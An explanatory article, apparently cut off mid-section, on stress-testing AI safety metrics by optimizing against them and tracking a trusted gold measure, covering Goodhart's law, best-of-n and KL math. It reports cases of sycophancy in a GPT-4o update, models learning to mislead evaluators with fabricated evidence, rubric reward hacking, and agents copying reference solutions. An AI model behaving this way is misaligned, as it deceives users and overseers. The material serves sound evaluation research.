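# Testing a safety metric by optimizing against it while tracking a gold measure

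## Why a metric is tested by optimizing against it

Developers of AI models often cannot easily measure what they care about most, such as whether a model is honest or whether its advice does harm. Instead they use a proxy score, such as a classifier's output, the share of users who click a thumbs-up, or another model's rating. A score can be accurate on every output that anyone has checked and still fail as a training target, because training favors whatever raises the score, including outputs that it wrongly rates highly. Developers can look for this weakness before committing to a training run by optimizing against the score a little harder at each step and using a slower, more trusted measurement to check whether the outputs are getting better.

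### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 the problem reached ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On Thursday the 24th OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed what they said, whether or not it was true or wise. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models, quotes a chat in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and the model answered, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday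 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, rating the responses with a set of reward signals, and making the higher-rated ones more likely. According to the postmortem, the April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, this signal and several other changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the evaluations and the user test, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

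Lambert thinks the model was pushed too far toward an imperfect score, in a training run that "looked healthy on their metrics". That reading is plausible, but confirming it would take a series of scores from across the run, which this test is designed to produce and OpenAI did not publish. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model first improved and then got worse, or whether the new mix of rewards made it worse from the start.

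### The basic terms

A *policy* is the model whose outputs someone is optimizing. Formally, it gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. For example, if a user asks whether a weak business plan is good, a policy might praise the plan half the time and criticize it the other half.

Most of the early work on this subject uses a training method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, usually by showing people two answers and recording which one they prefer, and use these to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher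 scores. If the people comparing medical answers tend to pick the longer one, the reward model will tend to give long answers high scores.

The reward model's score is an example of a *proxy*, the easily computed metric that would serve as the training target. The *gold measure* is a more trusted measurement of the same property that takes more effort to obtain and that nobody optimizes during the test. For the medical answers, it might be a physician's check of each claim. Real gold measures are imperfect, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) advises researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as infallible.

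*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school that is judged by its exam results will teach to the exam, and the results will then reveal less about what the pupils know. The law doesn't specify how much *optimization pressure* a measure can take, meaning how hard a developer can select for a high proxy score before the measure fails. Some measures may stay reliable for as long as anyone needs them.

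*Overoptimization* is the range of optimization pressure in which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word in this strict sense. Lambert uses it more loosely for the whole pattern in which the true objective gets better and then worse, and he distinguishes it from overfitting. A student who memorizes the answers to last year's history exam has overfitted and will do badly on new questions. A student who has learned to write the confident, fluent essays that examiners like, without learning much history, will still do well on them. Held-out data can therefore detect overfitting, but detecting overoptimization requires a different kind of evaluation.

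The last term is *KL divergence*, which measures how far optimization has moved the policy from where it started. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

summed over all possible outputs y. The unit is the nat. Suppose the policy that praised the weak business plan half the time now praises it 90 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If nothing has changed, it is zero. For a sense of scale, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. To move the distribution as far by drawing many outputs for each prompt and keeping only the top-scoring one, a developer would have to draw around 60,000.

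### Checking a metric and optimizing it

People usually validate a metric by labeling a set of outputs and counting how often the metric agrees with the labels. The resulting accuracy describes the metric's performance on those outputs, which normally come from a model not yet optimized against it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that "Optimization changes which samples appear."

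Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, illustrate the difference with a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among many human drivers. The true goal was to keep total commute time low, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary driving the proxy is good, because higher speeds clearly correlate with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximize average speed, the cars learned to block the highway on-ramps. Average speed rose because traffic already on the highway flowed freely, while the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so a larger sample of ordinary driving would have done little to reveal the flaw.

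Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same thing in all five settings they tried. The proxy correlated with the true reward on the behavior of a sensible starting policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint left the true reward lower than it was at the start.

| Setting | How the proxy departs from the goal | True reward at the start | True reward after optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed replaces commute time | −2.28 | −57.38 |
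| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| RLHF | A smaller reward model stands in for a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering robot | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

They count a policy as failing only if its true reward falls below that of the starting policy. This is more lenient than the definition of overoptimization, because a policy can be optimized well past the peak of its gold score and still be better than the starting policy.

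In on-ramp blocking, optimization takes the policy into situations that the original data never covered. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that the same can happen with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit.

But the policy need not move far from its starting point, because, as Wahi stresses, a proxy may already contain a large error nearby that optimization can concentrate on. For example, a safety monitor might wrongly give its highest score to one harmful output in every thousand outputs and make no other mistakes. Its accuracy would be 99.9 percent, and a test set of a few hundred outputs would probably show no errors. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With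 the same model and monitor throughout, a harmful output is selected 1 percent of the time when n = 10, about 10 percent when n = 100, and about 63 percent when n = 1,000.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general result that covers this example. Let U be an output's rank on the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-n selection changes the frequency of any trait by exactly n times the covariance between the trait and Uⁿ⁻¹, taken over the starting model's outputs. When n is large, Uⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except at the very top of the ranking, so selection depends almost entirely on the few outputs that score highest. Accuracy gives every output in the test set equal weight, so a metric can be accurate and still do badly under this kind of selection.

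Conversely, a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, and Wahi notes that selecting on it does no systematic harm.

The evidence that preference training makes models more sycophantic is mixed. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoring agreement were common, and that these rewards caused behavior to drift in every configuration they examined. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open model families through successive training stages on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference stage was not reinforcement learning on live user ratings,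 so the result doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal of April 2025 as a cause of sycophancy. It does count against assuming that every preference-based proxy will fail in the same way. The theorem also counts against this assumption. It shows that amplification depends on which outputs a particular proxy ranks highest for a particular model, so researchers have to measure amplification case by case.

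### The test in five steps

1. Freeze the proxy. Its weights, prompt and thresholds stay fixed for the whole test, because a developer who repairs the proxy halfway through ends up with a curve that describes no single metric. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* extends the rule to the sample of tasks and to the procedure that produces the outputs. Otherwise analysts can keep adjusting the statistic or the threshold until the proxy looks stable.

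2. Choose a gold measure. It has to cover the failure that the developer is worried about, which is harder than it sounds. Had OpenAI used its test on a small group of users as the gold measure in April 2025, the result might well have been reassuring, since those users liked the sycophantic model. Ratings from people instructed to look for unwarranted agreement would have had a better chance.

3. Raise the pressure in steps. With best-of-n this means increasing n. With reinforcement learning it means training for longer, or weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. A single setting is not enough, because the direction of an effect can change: Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare outputs with extremely high rewards can make strong optimization amplify a trait that weak optimization suppresses.

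4. Measure both scores at each step, on the same outputs, beginning with the unoptimized model. The two scores seldom share a scale, so the difference between them means little by itself, and Wahi recommends reporting each one separately.

5. Compare the curves and decide. The simplest warning is a gold score that peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps climbing. A gold score that never moves is also bad news. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate awarded by an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Depending on the curves, the developer may train on the proxy, train on it only up to a certain pressure, or keep it out of training and use it for evaluation alone.

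### What the result is meant to forecast

The purpose is to predict how much a learned model "can be safely optimized against", in the words of Gao and colleagues. From the curves, a developer should be able to estimate where the gold score will peak in a full training run, how much real improvement is available before the peak, and how steep the decline is afterwards. The curves also show the proxy score at the peak, which is useful later, when the proxy may be the only score that is practical to compute at every step. Accuracy on a fixed test set provides none of these numbers, and in experiments it has been a poor guide to how training will go.

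Such a forecast involves some extrapolation. Selecting among the outputs of an unchanged model takes less compute than full training, which changes the model itself, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the two methods search different regions of behavior and produce different curves. The forecast also applies only to one proxy, one starting policy and one set of prompts. For the April 2025 update, a useful forecast would only have needed to estimate, before any user tried the new model, how much weight the thumbs-up signal could be given without making replies worse by a measure other than users' approval.

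## Choosing and paying for the gold measure

Detecting a small change in a gold measure can take thousands of checks. Suppose people approve of a model's answers about half the time, and a developer wants to know whether harder optimization has lowered that rate by five percentage points. With N checks at each of two optimization levels, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.96·√(0.5/N), so the developer needs roughly 770 checks per level to tell a five-point drop from chance. A curve with ten levels then takes about 7,700 checks. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts spent over an hour per comparison on average. At that rate, one person would need nearly four years of full-time work to produce one curve.

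Cheaper gold measures exist, but each has its own way of going wrong.

| Gold measure | Cost of one check | Reason to trust it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Minutes or hours of paid time | Closest to what people want | People miss errors, especially in persuasive outputs |
| Larger reward model or AI judges | A model call | Applies one standard to every output | May share the proxy's errors |
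| Exact answer or test suite | Almost nothing | A program compares the result with a known answer | Few tasks have one, and it ignores how the model got there |
| Simulator state | One simulated run | Records physical events directly | The simulation may differ from the real world |
| Planted ground truth | Almost nothing after the planting | Researchers created the failure, so they know where it is | Planted failures may not resemble natural ones |

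### Human judgment

For a property such as helpfulness, people's considered opinion is close to what the developer wants to measure, but people often disagree. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. The grader seems like good value for money, but we can't tell from its agreement on ordinary outputs whether optimization could exploit its remaining errors.

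Hiring more people doesn't necessarily help, because annotators can all make the same mistake, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators can also be misled when they see only part of what happened. The paper describes a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using human ratings of flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead, where they couldn't tell that it wasn't reaching for the object. In another study the paper cites, people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no deadline.

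The most worrying evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known correct answers. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with a reward model built for that task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with a general-purpose one. In programming, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

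The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and fabricated more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. If these evaluators had supplied the gold score, it would have risen with the proxy, and the metric would have passed the test even though optimizing against it wasn't making the model any better.

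People can still serve as a gold measure. The answer key for the reading task also came from people, three to five per question, who had no time limit. A developer who can't afford to have people check every output that carefully can still pay them to check a small sample.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model of 6 billion parameters as the gold model and treating its scores as the truth. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer that the gold model scored higher always counted as preferred. The researchers produced 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*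 (2023) explains that researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy because real human preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

With this synthetic design, a gold check takes one model call, so researchers can make the many thousands of measurements that a detailed curve requires. They can also vary the proxy's size or training data while keeping the definition of truth fixed, which would be hard with a changing group of human annotators.

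In real training, though, the proxy differs from the labels, and the labels differ from what people want. The synthetic design includes only the first gap. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as its main limitation, and note that human labelers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match their intent. The failure that Wen and colleagues observed can't occur in a synthetic experiment, because the gold model is right by definition. Synthetic labels are also unrealistically consistent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used the same design because human analysis was unaffordable, notes that human preferences vary more than a model's judgments.

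Another objection, which Gao and colleagues raise, is that the results may not transfer, because reward models resemble each other more than they resemble people. Their gold model and proxies were all built on GPT-3, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same errors if they share a base architecture or a developer, or if they are individually accurate. If both reward models overrate confident answers, optimization will make answers more confident and both scores will rise, so the curve won't reveal a problem that a person might have noticed. I suspect synthetic curves are too optimistic for this reason, but nobody can confirm that without an independent measure of the truth.

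### Exact answers

In mathematics, an answer key can serve as the gold measure. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes a verifier trained to estimate whether a solution was correct. The researchers used it to pick the best of many solutions and checked the picks against an answer key. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall, apparently because a wider search found more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. There was no gold reward model, so errors shared between reward models can't explain the decline.

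Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared the two kinds of gold measure, using a gold reward model for one and the correctness of the answer for the other. Their proxies were 14 publicly available reward models rather than models trained on a gold model's labels. Each proxy chose among 1,024 answers to each of 500 math problems, which took over 500,000 model calls per proxy. The researchers assessed the choices with both gold measures and tested how well 16 benchmark designs predicted overoptimization under each. For one policy, the strength of the relationship (r²) differed by at most 0.006 between the two measures. For the other, it differed by up to 0.11 and was always higher when the gold measure was correctness.

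A gold reward model can be a decent substitute for the truth, but Kim and colleagues needed an answer key to find out which model performed best at picking one answer out of 64. A developer who wants a gold model for honesty has no such key. In Kim and colleagues' safety experiment, another language model judged whether the policy had refused a request, and they blame its judgments for unstable results. The math experiments are good evidence that overoptimization isn't an artifact of the synthetic design, but much weaker evidence that a synthetic curve gives the right numbers for a safety metric.

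Exact checkers also make mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined programs that compare a model's answer with a key. More than 99 percent of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86 percent of correct answers. They might reject "180 minutes" because the key has "3 hours." They missed more correct answers as the models became stronger. If optimization leads a policy to write correct answers in stranger formats, the gold score will fall even though the answers are no worse.

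The opposite error is to accept a right answer that the model reached by bad reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. Accuracy was lower under this check than when only final answers were graded, and sampling more solutions did not close the gap. On harder problems, a larger share of the solutions with correct final answers had flawed reasoning. If a developer cares about sound reasoning, the answer key is also a proxy.

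Software tests can accept incorrect repairs and reject correct ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an effort to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Among the top 30 submissions, the new tests rejected about 20 percent of the repairs that the original tests had accepted, and every submission changed rank. The paper also reports that OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found that at least 59.4 percent of those tasks had tests that reject correct repairs.

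*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) scores models' explanations exactly, which is possible because the task is small. The models explained why a program had allowed or blocked a request by citing some of ten features, such as the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision and score each explanation against those sets. The proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so a model could satisfy it by citing nearly every feature. After training, the proxy score was 0.940, while the exact score on held-out cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. This gold measure is about as trustworthy as one can be, but it requires a decision rule that a computer can enumerate, and no such rule exists for whether advice is harmful.

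### Simulators and planted failures

In robotics, a simulator can supply the gold measure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged robot behavior from simulated joint positions and contacts, which their image-based reward models never received. They repeated the comparison on a physical robot. The physical trials matter because a policy might succeed by exploiting an error in the simulated physics. Researchers also have to decide in advance which events count as failures.

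For properties such as honesty, researchers can plant failures, for example by instructing a model to assert something it knows to be false. They then know which statements are lies without asking anyone to judge them. But planted failures can differ from those that arise naturally. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, detected those programs with an AUROC of 99.3 percent. AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, and 50 percent is chance. When Wen and colleagues applied a similar probe to the errors their own model had picked up in ordinary training, it did little better than guessing, a weakness that a test using only planted errors would have missed.

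### Independence, secrecy and rechecking

Whichever gold measure a developer chooses, its errors should differ from the proxy's, and using a different judge may not be enough to ensure that. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. One model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different developers served as the reference. On medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained model's answers 85.8 percent of the time when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4 percent of the time when it judged without it.

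This probably happened because about 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. A gold measure that reused the rubric would have had the same bias, however capable the judges were. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth, and the judges' verdicts without the rubric aren't ground truth either. Still, such a large disagreement would be a good reason to pay for some expert checks before training on the rubric.

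Adding more judges has limited value. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that comparing judges can't expose an error they all share, and that judges from different providers don't necessarily fail independently. It is probably safer to use a different kind of evidence, such as a physician's check when the proxy is a model's opinion of a medical answer.

The optimizer must also have no access to the gold measure. This is simple in ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, the setup in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the gold judge only during evaluation. Agents that can browse the web or read files are harder to shut out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that a frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those results held up after the researchers blocked access to the site.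 In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents with file access ran in folders that contained the results of earlier evaluations. Developers can also leak the gold measure by repeatedly using it to choose between training runs.

The developer needs to recheck the gold measure on the optimized outputs. A judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* matched human labels 80 percent of the time on the 15 cases its developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent on the full suite of 54. Optimization can make outputs more unusual than anything in either set. One way to do this check is to have the most careful reviewers available label a random sample of outputs from the highest level of optimization pressure, then compare the gold measure's error rate on that sample with its error rate on the original model's outputs. If the error rate has risen sharply, the gold curve is unreliable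 at that pressure, even if it looks smooth.

### How many clean checks are enough

An average can't rule out a rare but serious failure, and neither can a short run of clean checks. If a failure occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent checks is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

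With 300 clean checks, the failure rate could still be about 1 percent. Each tenfold improvement in the bound costs ten times as much.

| Clean checks | Failure rate still possible | Hours at 10 minutes each | Hours at 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5 | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 | 30,000 |

These figures apply to a single level of pressure and hold only if the checks are independent. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 300 prompts, because a failure may depend on the prompt.

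The calculation also assumes that the gold measure catches every failure. If it catches only a fraction s, the bound becomes 3/(sN). In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators on the reading task with the task-specific reward model recognized 59 percent of wrong answers before training and about 35 percent afterwards. At those detection rates, if 300 checks found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.7 percent before training and 2.9 percent after it.

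Selection can reduce the number of gold checks needed to find some failures. Take the earlier monitor, where one output in a thousand is harmful and gets the top score. If a developer runs best-of-n selection N times, the chance of never selecting a harmful output is 0.999 to the power nN. For a 95 percent chance of seeing one, nN must be about 3,000. That means 3,000 gold checks on the unoptimized model, but only 300 when n = 10 and 30 when n = 100, because the proxy screens the other outputs. This reduction applies only to failures that the proxy ranks at the top. Selection makes harmful outputs with mediocre scores rarer, so finding none under strong selection is weak evidence of how often the original model produces them.

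## Applying pressure in measured steps

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to raise optimization pressure by a known amount, because the model stays fixed and the developer changes only n. For each prompt, the developer records the selected output's proxy score and measures its gold score. Averaging each score over many prompts gives one point on the proxy curve and one on the gold curve. Repeating this with a larger n gives the next pair of points.

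Gao and colleagues list the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy was a small reward model with 12 million parameters.

| n | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
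| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranks the right answer first only at n = 10, because larger samples contain wrong answers that it scores higher. The gold model also makes a mistake, scoring the pothole slightly above the sponge. Gold scores for a single prompt fluctuate like this, and the trend becomes clear only in the average over many prompts.

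Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the outputs, so, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out, any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the winners unchanged. A developer can therefore apply the same n to a monitor that reports probabilities and to a reward model with an arbitrary scale. The researchers used this property to compare three reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. As they raised n to 2,048, summaries chosen by ROUGE got worse much sooner than those chosen by the reward models.

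### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The distance that best-of-n moves the output distribution depends only on n. Let u be an output's rank on the proxy, again on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random output is equally likely to have any rank, so the density of u is 1. The best of n outputs ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the best output's rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹.

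Selection changes how often each rank occurs and nothing else, so the KL divergence between the two output distributions equals the divergence between these two densities:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du.

The last integral equals −1/n, which leaves

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

OpenAI gives a rough explanation for the divergence. If a developer kept only outputs from the top 1/n of the ranking, each of them would become n times as likely, so the divergence would be exactly ln n. The best of n outputs sometimes falls below the top 1/n, so the actual divergence is lower, by almost one nat when n is large.

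| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL | Winner's average rank, n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.985 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.999 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 2.83 | 0.9999 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.99998 |

Once n is fairly large, each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats, so it makes sense to multiply n by a constant factor at each step instead of adding a constant amount. High pressure quickly becomes impractical, because reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion outputs for every prompt.

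Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation above assumes that ranks are continuous, but a real model can produce the same output twice. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the proxy scores 1 higher. Selection can at most make the answer 1 certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

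If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For answers several sentences long, δ is usually so small that the error is negligible. The formula can be badly wrong for one-word verdicts, or for a model that often gives the same stock refusal. If the output that the proxy scores highest is a refusal the model already writes 10 percent of the time, the divergence can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Ties in the proxy score also limit the divergence. If the proxy is a monitor that only passes or fails outputs, and it passes half of them, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

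This error makes a proxy look safer than it is. A gold curve that stays flat up to an estimated 5.9 nats suggests robustness, but the developer may have applied less than one nat of pressure. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses the original model's probability of writing the selected output. Their estimate is never higher than the standard formula's, and it stayed close to the true value in their numerical tests.

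### Estimating every n from one pool

A developer can estimate the gold score at n = 1,000 by drawing 1,000 outputs, measuring the gold score of the one that scores highest on the safety metric, and repeating with fresh outputs until the average settles. This is inefficient because each batch of 1,000 outputs yields only one gold score, and only for n = 1,000. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives a more efficient method.

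The developer draws one pool of N outputs per prompt and sorts them by proxy score from worst to best. The pool contains C(N, n) different subsets of size n, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The output ranked i from the bottom wins in every subset that consists of itself and n − 1 lower-ranked outputs, and there are C(i−1, n−1) of those. The estimated gold score is therefore a weighted average of the pool's gold scores, in which output i has the weight

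C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

For example, a pool of four outputs might have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gold scores of 2, 5, 8 and 3, in the same order. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs, and best-of-n selects the output with the higher proxy score from each. It never selects the first output, and it selects the second once, the third twice and the fourth three times. The estimated gold score is (0·2 + 1·5 + 2·8 + 3·3)/6 = 5.0. The same four outputs also give estimates for n = 1, 3 and 4.

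| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy score | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The estimator is unbiased because every subset is a fair sample of size n. For pools of realistic size, the binomial coefficients are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, but *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that cancels the large factors first.

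Estimates are noisy when n is close to the pool size N. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used pools of 8,192 outputs for each of 128 prompts and raised n to 8,192. At that point each pool has only one subset of size n, so each prompt contributes a single output and the average rests on 128 gold scores. A pool several times larger than the highest n gives a less noisy estimate.

The weights also show which outputs are most worth checking with an expensive gold measure. At n = 64, the top 5 percent of a large pool carries about 96 percent of the weight. A developer who can't check the whole pool could pick outputs at random in proportion to their weights, and the average of their gold scores would still be unbiased.

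When the proxy is noisy, as with an AI judge that gives different scores on repeated calls, the winner will often be an output that got a lucky score. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the scores that picked the winner can overstate its expected score, and that scoring the winner once more removes the bias. The gold curve doesn't have this problem as long as the gold scores aren't used to choose the winner.

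### Exponential tilting

Developers who train on a proxy usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. If r(y) is the proxy score of output y, the training objective is

average of r(y) under π − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where λ sets the strength of the optimization. A larger λ means a weaker penalty. The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ·r(y)) / Z,

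where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score, which is why researchers call this *exponential tilting*.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting the formula for π_λ into the objective turns it into

(1/λ) · [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π_λ)].

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π_λ. An imperfect training run that produces some other π falls short of this maximum by KL(π ‖ π_λ)/λ.

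A developer can approximate the tilted policy without training by reweighting a pool of outputs. For the four outputs above, the average gold score is 4.5 with no tilting, 4.6 with λ = 0.5, and 4.3 with λ = 1, where the weights are 3, 9, 24 and 64 percent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* applied this procedure to the same pools of 8,192 outputs it used for best-of-n.

Unlike best-of-n, tilting depends on the size of the proxy scores as well as their order. Suppose the top output in the small pool had a proxy score of 10 instead of 4. Best-of-n would still select each output with the same probability, but tilting with λ = 1 would give the top output 99.9 percent of the weight. If training will use the raw proxy score, tilting can reveal a problem with a few extreme scores that best-of-n would not show.

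Tilting also helps explain why many small training steps can add up to a large change. Some methods periodically replace the starting policy with the current one and measure the penalty from there. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns image-generating models, notes that the tilt can then accumulate. In the ideal case the exponents add, so ten rounds at λ = 0.1 produce the same policy as one round at λ = 1. A penalty that looks strict in every round may therefore place no limit on the total change.

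### Policy-gradient training

Reweighting a pool can only choose among outputs that the original model has already written. Policy-gradient training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and then samples new outputs from the changed model. Gao and colleagues used the common method *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, which repeats the following loop:

1. The current policy writes a batch of outputs and the proxy scores them.
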